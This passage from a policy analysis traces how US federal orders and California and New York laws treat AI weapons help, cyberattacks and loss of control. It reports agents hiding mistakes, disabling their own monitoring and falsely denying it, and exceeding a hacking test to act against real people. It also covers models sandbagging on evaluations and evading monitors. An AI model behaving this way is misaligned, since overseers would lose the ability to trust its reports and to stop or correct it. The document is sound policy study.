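The difficulty comes mostly from "permitting", which normally means letting someone else do something. Anderljung and colleagues, whose paper supplied most of the phrase, had written "evading", and a footnote makes clear that they meant evasion by the model itself. They worried about AI systems that develop both "the ability and the propensity to deceive their users". The order's drafters may have changed the verb only to match the other two examples, which begin with "lowering" and "enabling", but the change allowed other readings.

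| Who escapes control or oversight | Invented example | Does it need a malicious person? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A coding agent reports that it ran safety checks when it had skipped them | No |
| A person using the model | A trader has a model write false records to mislead auditors | Yes |
| Another AI system | Someone uses a model to build an agent that its overseers can't follow | Not always |

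The history of the phrase suggests that the evader is the model. So does the word "human", since few people would describe a dishonest trader as escaping *human* control. But the definition's last sentence fits a person better, because it refers to safeguards to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities", and no user is taking advantage of a capability when a model deceives its own developer.

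The other terms are also open to interpretation. Control means being able to direct, correct or stop a model, while oversight means being able to see and review what it does. A model that falsified its records but stopped when told to would have evaded oversight but not control. Deception creates a false belief, while obfuscation makes something hard to understand, as when programmers deliberately write unreadable code. Nobody fully understands the internal calculations of any large model, but that alone probably doesn't count as obfuscation here, because "through means of" implies that the obscurity has to help the evasion succeed.

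Section 3(k) has a deeper problem because it classifies models by "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks. This works for weapons, where the user supplies the malicious intention and only the model's ability is in question. For evasion, the model's own tendencies matter just as much. The definition would cover a model that could deceive its developer expertly but never did, yet exclude one that constantly tried and failed, even though the second would give its developer more reason to worry. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed assessing models for controllability as well as for dangerous capabilities. The order's drafters took the phrase about evasion but did not require the controllability assessment.

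### What the government did with the category

The order assigned particular departments reports, tests or pilot projects on weapons and cyberattacks, but it commissioned no report on evasion of human control and put no agency in charge of the issue. The nearest item on the interim list of red-teaming topics was "self-replication or propagation". This is a poor substitute, because a model could copy itself openly or deceive its developer without making a copy.

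The order's definition of red-teaming includes the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", so the testing guidelines it requested could have covered a model's own conduct. The July 2024 draft of those guidelines instead treated deception as a form of misuse by people. When the U.S. AI Safety Institute later recommended which known risks developers should consider, it named CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images, but not deception.

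The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, also took "deception and obfuscation" to mean intentional misuse, and thought the draft's focus on such misuse was too narrow (CDT, 2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI, accepted that the draft covered only misuse but looked forward to future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend (MIRI, 2024). In the second draft, in January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute narrowed the scope instead, dropping deception and adding a footnote that excluded accidental harms.

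In his October 2024 memorandum on national security, President Biden gave the institute the job of testing models for autonomy, which is one part of the loss-of-control problem, and acknowledged that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". But loss of control was not among the five topics on which the White House said the institute should advise developers. The closest topic was how to prevent "malicious or improper use".

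The report on the US AI Safety Institute's best-documented test of that period contains little about evasion of human control. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, and reported on biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They said they tested AI development partly because a general model might help someone build a specialised harmful one, which is also a form of misuse.

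One group of tasks, which the British institute called "Avoid Shutdown" and filed under software engineering, came close to the third category. An agent had to make sure that a program would finish a small job after the agent stopped running, even if an adversary interfered. The testers had told the agent to do this, so the result measured skill and could not show whether a model would resist shutdown without being told to.

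### The case for listing it beside weapons and attacks

The best argument for including evasion of human control is that a model capable of it could undermine the tests for other risks. A company that measures a model's knowledge of pathogens or its skill at hacking assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. If the model deliberately performed badly, the company could in good faith report reassuring results that were wrong. Section 4.2 of the order relied almost entirely on companies' own test results, so the government had good reason to ask whether models could deceive their testers.

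Severity is another reason. When a criminal misuses a hosted model, the developer can close the account or withdraw the model. These remedies are less dependable if the developer can't trust the model's reports or reliably stop it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that controlling such a system "could be extremely challenging". They cited researchers who argued that deception might be the default result of the training methods then in use, but did not treat the point as settled.

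Developers could also have started testing straight away. The seven companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023 had already agreed to give attention to self-replication. The British shutdown tasks, which came a year later, were exercises that would take a human expert 5 to 30 minutes. Tests like these can give early warning that the relevant skills are improving, though they can't prove that a model is safe. The order's definition only triggered a duty to report, so including the category by mistake would have done little harm.

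### The case against

Paul Scharre's description of the definition's risks as "somewhat speculative" applied to all three categories, but in 2023 evasion of human control had the least evidence. People had built chemical weapons and broken into computers long before AI, which gives analysts a baseline for judging how much a model adds, but they have no such baseline for a model that escapes its developer's control. In the same set of notes from CNAS, Caleb Withers observed that disputes over the strength and scope of AI regulation often depend on how soon people expect serious threats, and that nobody can predict exactly when new abilities will appear. People who expected deceptive models within a few years would naturally want the definition to cover them, which would seem a distraction to people who thought such models were decades away.

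Measurement is a harder problem, because a model that passes a test for deception may be either honest or good at deceiving testers. MIRI doubted that the evaluations of 2024 were reliable enough to guide decisions even about misuse, and warned against "a false sense of security". It expected that weak arguments about whether a model had stayed within a risk threshold would be even less valid for misaligned AI.

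MIRI wanted developers to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. For instance, it wanted them to release powerful models only in ways they could reverse and, for the most severe risks, to make an affirmative case for safety that outsiders would assess. NIST had drawn nearly the opposite lesson that summer, when it left speculative risks out of its guide to generative AI. MIRI's position is more convincing for harms that would be difficult to undo, though it doesn't make clear when a regulator could stop being cautious.

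The objection that best fits the order's text is that evasion and misuse are different kinds of problem. Most of the order's measures against misuse are meant to keep dangerous people from getting help from AI. Controlling a model that misleads its overseers requires other measures, such as close monitoring, limits on what it can access and a reliable way to stop it. These measures have to start inside the company, because a developer may use a model for its own work long before the public can.

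Misuse and evasion of human control overlap somewhat. MIRI pointed out that malicious people might make accidents more likely by running powerful models without proper precautions or using them to speed up unsafe AI development. This overlap gives the people working on misuse and on control a reason to talk to each other, but one definition still wouldn't suit both.

### What happened in 2026

Better evidence came after the order was revoked. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on what *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (ABC News, 2026) called "unexpected or concerning behavior" in its models. They were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). One concerned an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI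 Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarized the six as models hiding mistakes and breaking rules.

Four more reports followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By then the company had published 19 cases. Days later it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

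Not all of these cases fit section 3(k)(iii). An agent that openly breaks a rule has evaded control without deceiving anyone. Hiding a mistake is closer to the order's wording, and falsely denying that monitoring was weakened is closer still. The disclosures also can't show how common such behaviour is, because outsiders don't know how many tasks the company's agents completed without trouble or how many incidents the company missed. The delay in finding the two critical cases suggests that it may have missed some.

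The British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had a problem similar to OpenAI's. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing in October: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs them. The incident began as an exercise in the order's second category and became a problem of control, so a regulator who treated the two subjects as entirely separate would have had trouble classifying it.

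On 2 December the institute then published a broader study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. Developers now commonly use a second AI model as the monitor. It reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes down as it works, or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. The institute had warned in May that the conditions for this kind of oversight were likely to erode, and then tracked them in its pre-release tests of frontier models. The study found many of those conditions weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

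According to the institute's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at following instructions to control what their written reasoning shows. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring models.

This is good evidence of ability but weaker evidence of any wish to evade, because the testers asked for some of the behaviour, and a model that works out an answer without writing down the steps need not be hiding anything. The incidents are some evidence of tendencies, but they are anecdotes that organisations reported about their own systems. Together, the evidence makes the third category much harder to dismiss than it was in 2023, though it does not show that any model has carried out a lasting plan to escape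 human control.

### Early and misplaced

The evasion category was both early and misplaced. Being early was not a major fault, because the definition was intended for learning about dangers before they became serious. Within three years, developers were reporting behaviour that partly matched the category's wording. State legislators also later included loss of control in their own definitions.

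Executive Order 14110 handled evasion of human control poorly by placing it in Section 3(k), which was built around what a person could do with a model. The agencies applying that section first treated evasion as another kind of misuse and then dropped it. A separate provision would have suited the subject better, with a lead agency, tests of how models behave when nobody has asked them to misbehave, and a duty to report incidents. Section 4.2 required companies to share the results of red-team tests, but an agent can also mislead its supervisors during ordinary work. Even if the order had still been in force in 2026, that requirement would not have clearly covered many of the incidents OpenAI chose to disclose.

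## What the revocation ended and what federal policy kept

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148. That order cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda and gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which dealt with what agencies had already done under Order 14110. Some press accounts conflate Trump's two orders and date the revocation to 23 January.

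Trump needed the second order because revoking an executive order cancels the president's instructions but not the work agencies have already finished, such as published reports and final regulations. A final regulation stays in force until the agency withdraws it by the proper procedure. In Order 14179, he therefore directed senior White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action agencies had taken under Order 14110. If an action conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI, the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

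### The administration's reasons

Order 14179 described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration was still criticizing those policies in June 2026, when the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) referred to the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

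The complaint about burdens makes more sense as a worry about where the reporting duty might lead than as an objection to the duty itself. The paperwork was light for companies of that size, but Commerce had just reused the order's compute threshold to control exports. The complaint about ideology concerned other parts of the order, such as its civil rights goals. In making these complaints, the new administration did not dispute that an AI model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, and it soon raised both dangers in its own documents.

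### What ended, changed and continued

| Work under Order 14110 | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in section 3(k) | Ended | It lost its force with the order |
| Reporting duty for developers and cluster owners | Ended | BIS ran one survey and never finished its rule |
| Security reviews of federal data | Ended | The instruction lapsed about two days before the reviews were due |
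| AI Safety Institute | Revised | Commerce renamed it and changed its priorities |
| Framework for screening synthetic DNA | Revised | The White House replaced it in November 2026 |
| Memoranda on the government's own use of AI | Revised | The White House budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
| Guidance for infrastructure risk assessments | Under revision | Homeland Security expects to finish in March 2027 |
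| Energy Department testbeds and model tests | Continuing | The department still described the programme in November 2026 |
| National Academies study on biosecurity | Completed | The academies published it in March 2025 |

Most of the work that survived had support beyond the order, such as the Energy Department's long-standing testbeds or the National Academies' contract, but the data reviews depended only on the president's instruction. The reporting duty also rested on a statute, the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not change. A later president could use that law to send AI companies a new survey if Congress keeps it in force.

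### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said national security had too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The centre kept much of the institute's testing work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was told to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had given the institute those three subjects as well as system autonomy, which the new list omitted.

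Requiring a risk to be demonstrable favours dangers that a tester can measure in advance, such as a model's ability to find software flaws. A model's tendency to mislead its developer may become visible only after something has gone wrong, as it did in several of OpenAI's incidents in 2026.

In the mandate, Lutnick also wanted CAISI to assess AI systems from rival countries, including any backdoors or other covert malicious behaviour, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Looking for hidden behaviour in foreign models is somewhat similar to the concern in the Biden order's third category, section 3(k)(iii). But that section was apparently about models that escape everybody's control, while a backdoor serves whoever put it there.

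### The Action Plan's wording

In July 2025 the White House (2025) published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Order 14179 had requested. It warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons". The plan thus restored the first two Biden categories within six months, reversing their order and adding explosives.

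The new wording is looser than section 3(k). It does not mention non-experts, specify how far a model must lower the barrier to a weapon, or limit cyberattacks to those that exploit software flaws. That makes it a poor definition, but the looseness does little harm because the White House was using the wording to choose subjects for testing. A tester working from the plan could include phishing or help for a trained chemist.

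The plan did not explain why it added explosives. CBRNE is a standard term among soldiers and emergency services, so the plan may simply have used the familiar acronym. The addition still matters because attackers use explosives far more often than the other four kinds of weapon, and information about explosives has been public for much longer. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much a model adds to what people can already find, and that question is therefore harder to answer for explosives than for pathogens.

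The White House also had a reason for testing that the Biden order had not emphasised. It reasoned that because American companies led the field, foreign adversaries would probably soon have models with the same dangers as American ones. On this view, testing an American model provides useful intelligence even if its developer has excellent safeguards.

The plan put CAISI in charge of these evaluations, working with agencies that had the relevant expertise. It also proposed stricter DNA screening and a centre where companies could share information about AI security threats. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as a research priority alongside work on controlling AI systems. It argues that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Control thus remained a research subject, but with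 no lead agency for incidents and no duty to report them. The plan made recommendations to agencies and did not require AI companies to report anything.

### Executive Order 14409

Federal policy became stricter in 2026 as the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos Preview became clear. Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May, but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and the final order asked for at most 30.

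Section 3, the central provision of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set a 60-day deadline for creating a system to review models. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through CISA. These departments had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST.

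The system is supposed to work like this:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next. The aim is to let them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

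The government's 30-day review period comes before the release to trusted partners, though many news reports describe it as the period before the public release. If a company gives its partners a long period of early access, the public release might come months after the government's review. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a week would still comply with the framework.

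The director of the NSA makes the key determination after consulting other officials, and on a strict reading that determination is where the threshold lies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the order to have the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It warns that nobody outside the process with the right expertise could then catch a mistake.

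The NSA was a natural choice to test hacking skill because it knows how sophisticated attackers work and Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already assigned it the classified cyber tests. But the memorandum also gave the AI Safety Institute a leading role, while Order 14409 makes the institute's parent agency only one of the bodies to consult.

Most of the rest of the order is about defence. Section 2 told agencies to protect their own networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The government may therefore want a small hospital to use a model that it also considers dangerous enough to review. Section 4 told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction is less useful when an AI agent breaks in on its own during a test,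 because the main federal hacking offences require somebody to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

### How the two orders compare

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Order 14110. Comparing section 3 with the old definition and reporting duty shows the differences most clearly.

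| Feature | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the class | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Dangerous capabilities | Any serious risk to security, with CBRN weapons, cyber operations and evasion of control as examples | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Conditions on size and training | Broad data, self-supervision, tens of billions of parameters | None in the order |
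| First filter | Public compute threshold, 10^26 operations for most models | Classified score on a cyber benchmark |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce Secretary | Director of the NSA |
| Company's duty | Mandatory reports | Voluntary participation |
| What the government receives | Descriptions of training and security, and results of the company's own tests | Access to the model |
| Timing | During training, and before it for planned models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
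| Large computing clusters | Owners report them | Not covered |
| Power to stop a release | None | None in section 3 |

The new design is better in two ways. It measures a dangerous ability directly, so a model can qualify even if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the old threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. Government testers can also examine the model themselves instead of relying on the company's results.

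The drawback is that the government learns about a model later, and only if the developer chooses to tell it. If a developer stays silent, outsiders cannot tell from public figures whether its model should have gone through the review. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It added that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

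Funding is also uncertain. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds in 2027 for the clearinghouse that collects software flaws found by AI.

Before June 2026, NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it receive major new models before and after their release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for publishing test results. Order 14409 offered more companies the same kind of arrangement, but placed it under security agencies and limited it to one subject.

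### Memorandum 11 and the memorandum before it

On 5 June 2026, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. They must also work with companies to protect data centres and AI technology, for instance by sharing information and running joint tests. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the aim as guarding frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

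The memorandum requires AI systems that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This makes sense, since an officer needs to know that a system will stop when told to. But the requirement covers only these systems, so it would not apply to a model that deceives its developer during internal testing unless a security agency wanted to use that model.

It is less clear whether Biden's October 2024 memorandum is still in force. Order 14148 directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* still lists the October 2024 memorandum as enacted, while the archive lists Order 14110 as defunct. That is weak evidence that the testing duties remain in force, because an archive entry can be out of date and agencies can ignore a memorandum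 that no one has cancelled. In practice, much of the cyber, biological and chemical testing that the memorandum assigned now falls under Order 14409 and CAISI's mandate.

### The suspended Anthropic models

The government took much stronger action within weeks of the order. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, BIS sent Anthropic an export control directive in mid-June that forced it to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. The Congressional Research Service describes the episode more briefly, saying that Anthropic was required to suspend access to one frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

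American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. That may explain why Anthropic took the models offline instead of blocking customers abroad, though this is a guess. The suspension did not last, and by December Anthropic was offering the public a newer version, Fable 5.2.

At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. 高 reports that in some cases officials approved access customer by customer. The government was able to arrange both steps without section 3 of Order 14409, whose framework did not exist yet.

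### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The official gave no details of how the government would score the tests or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

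The next day officials presented it to representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so it may have been less finished than described. The National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce shared the work, with no single official in charge.

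The meeting did reveal that, for the time being, the review would apply only to closed models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported. The risks would suggest the opposite priority, because nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is most useful for open models. Officials could reply that open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that many come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer for a test by the NSA. Few developers might volunteer for those reasons, but that doesn't justify turning away an American developer who asks for a review.

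Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the use of executive power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its lawyers asked the court for expedited disclosure in the *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

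The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September and when Adam Conner reviewed the open questions for the legal publication Lawfare in mid-October. No report up to early December describes its release.

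Some of this secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills the agency found most worrying. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, though it also calls for confidentiality for the models companies hand over, to protect trade secrets. Nothing in it requires the government to hide how a company applies, who can become a trusted partner, or what happens if the NSA and a developer disagree.

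The Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to check the system without publishing the tests. The Defense Department would choose government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessment would take extra time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. Publishing the criteria would take few resources and would at least let a utility that wanted early access find out whether it qualified.

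### Where biology and loss of control went

Order 14409 does not mention loss of control or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its opening section refers generally to "new national security considerations", but a model must pass a benchmark that covers only cyber capabilities to become a covered frontier model. A model that gave excellent help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

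The framework is unpublished, but public accounts suggest that it goes no further than the order. Rozen describes the tests as measuring hacking capabilities, and The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says, based on leaks, that the framework did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. On the available evidence, the federal review of 2026 covers only cyber misuse, one of the Biden order's three categories.

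Testing for hacking skill covers part of the control problem. An agent needs many of a hacker's abilities to escape a test environment and enter another company's systems, so a high score is a warning sign for both misuse and loss of control. But the NSA's benchmark could miss a model with modest skills that keeps overstepping its instructions.

The government returned to the other subjects on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They also agreed to make sure that their models do not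 hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the results.

The clause about unintended hacking fits the incidents of 2026 better than section 3(k)(iii) did, because it does not require deception or a malicious user. The outside audit also goes beyond anything in Order 14110. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making industry self-regulation the official response to a run of safety failures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". The accord leaves roughly the same gap as the voluntary commitments of July 2023, since a company that skipped the audit would face embarrassment but no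 penalty under the accord's text.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

Section 3(c) of Order 14409 states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The order sets no penalty for staying out of the review. Even so, Ropes & Gray's analysis describes a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications", and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system.

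Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House has built a soft compliance system. In her view, once the White House decides that a model threatens national security, the company cannot realistically refuse, whatever the programme is officially called.

A licence normally means that a company may not act until the government agrees. Order 14409 imposes no such requirement, so a developer could lawfully release a model without contacting the NSA. The government came closer to licensing in June, when BIS made one company take models offline and officials decided which customers could use another company's model. Section 3(c) does not rule out such steps, because it limits only what section 3 authorises and does not affect export control powers. The June actions give developers a strong reason to volunteer in advance.

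So the critics are right about the pressure, though they attribute too much of it to the order. The arrangement also lacks some of the protections that a licensing law would usually give a company, such as published criteria, decision deadlines and a right of appeal. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint before the August meeting. They asked the White House for its standards and the basis for its restrictions on Anthropic, and wanted Congress to write public rules. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

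The companies disagree about what should replace it. Although Anthropic had lost access to its own market for a time, it supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block the deployment of dangerous models, according to 高. Google proposes that an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on models themselves, arguing that open weights help defenders and keep a few closed developers from dominating the market. By August the House had a bipartisan bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, and the Congressional Research Service had asked Congress to consider whether testing before release should stay voluntary.

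## State laws and company frameworks that use the same categories

The White House kept its review of new models voluntary, but California, New York and Illinois passed laws that leading developers have to obey. By October 2026, all three states had enacted rules on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as section 3(k) of Order 14110 did, but they word all three categories differently.

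### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, just over three months after Biden signed the order. The later text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covers large fine-tuned versions of those models. It defines "critical harm" mainly as one of the following:

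- Someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either carried them out or gave "precise instructions" for them.
- A model acting with "limited human oversight" does harm on that scale, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Order 14110 only required developers to submit reports, but California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required them to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

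An earlier draft of SB 1047 was closer to section 3(k) because it focused on what a model could do. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 Analysis*, the draft defined a "hazardous capability" as one that enabled harms "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model. This is the kind of marginal-risk test Kapoor and colleagues wanted. The later text replaced it with a looser test of whether the model "materially enabled" the harm, plus an exemption for information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere.

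Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later has the same limitation.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, and drops the cost test. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from models they use internally.

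A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Section 3(k) had no such figures. The incident must involve one of three things:

- "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits with "no meaningful human oversight"
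- the model "evading the control" of its developer or user

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are probably not "frontier models" under this law, based on Jared Kaplan's figures. If so, Anthropic did not have to publish transparency reports for them. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the definition should change.

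New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of the California text but keep several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

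The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, but its procedures are stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement, which is closer to a registration form than a safety licence, covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

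### How the tests changed

The order's example was limited to help for "non-experts," while the newer test of "expert-level assistance" depends on the level of help, regardless of who receives it. The newer test therefore covers help for a trained chemist stuck on one difficult step, which the order's example left out. But it may exclude a model that teaches beginners the basics, even if that lowers the barrier for them.

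Expert-level help can also make little difference, as the chemical plans in the trial by Gupta and colleagues showed. A model could therefore meet the "expert-level" part of the test without adding much danger. The requirement that the model "materially contribute" to the harm partly makes up for this.

Both laws also exempt information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore defend an answer by citing similar information in a textbook, but not a similar answer from a rival's chatbot. This keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, the problem Tse and colleagues had warned about. But the exemption depends on comparing pieces of information, so it is unclear how it would apply to a model that helps mainly by identifying a user's mistakes.

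On cyberattacks, the state laws are narrower than section 3(k) because their cyber clause applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight. It does not apply if a criminal uses a model to find a flaw and write an exploit, then directs the attack personally. The order's example would have covered a model capable of such work against a wide range of targets, and SB 1047 would have covered precise instructions for an attack on infrastructure.

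The loss-of-control category improved most. The new wording makes it clear that the model is the one evading control, and it does not require deception. Companies must instead report deception as a "critical safety incident" when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

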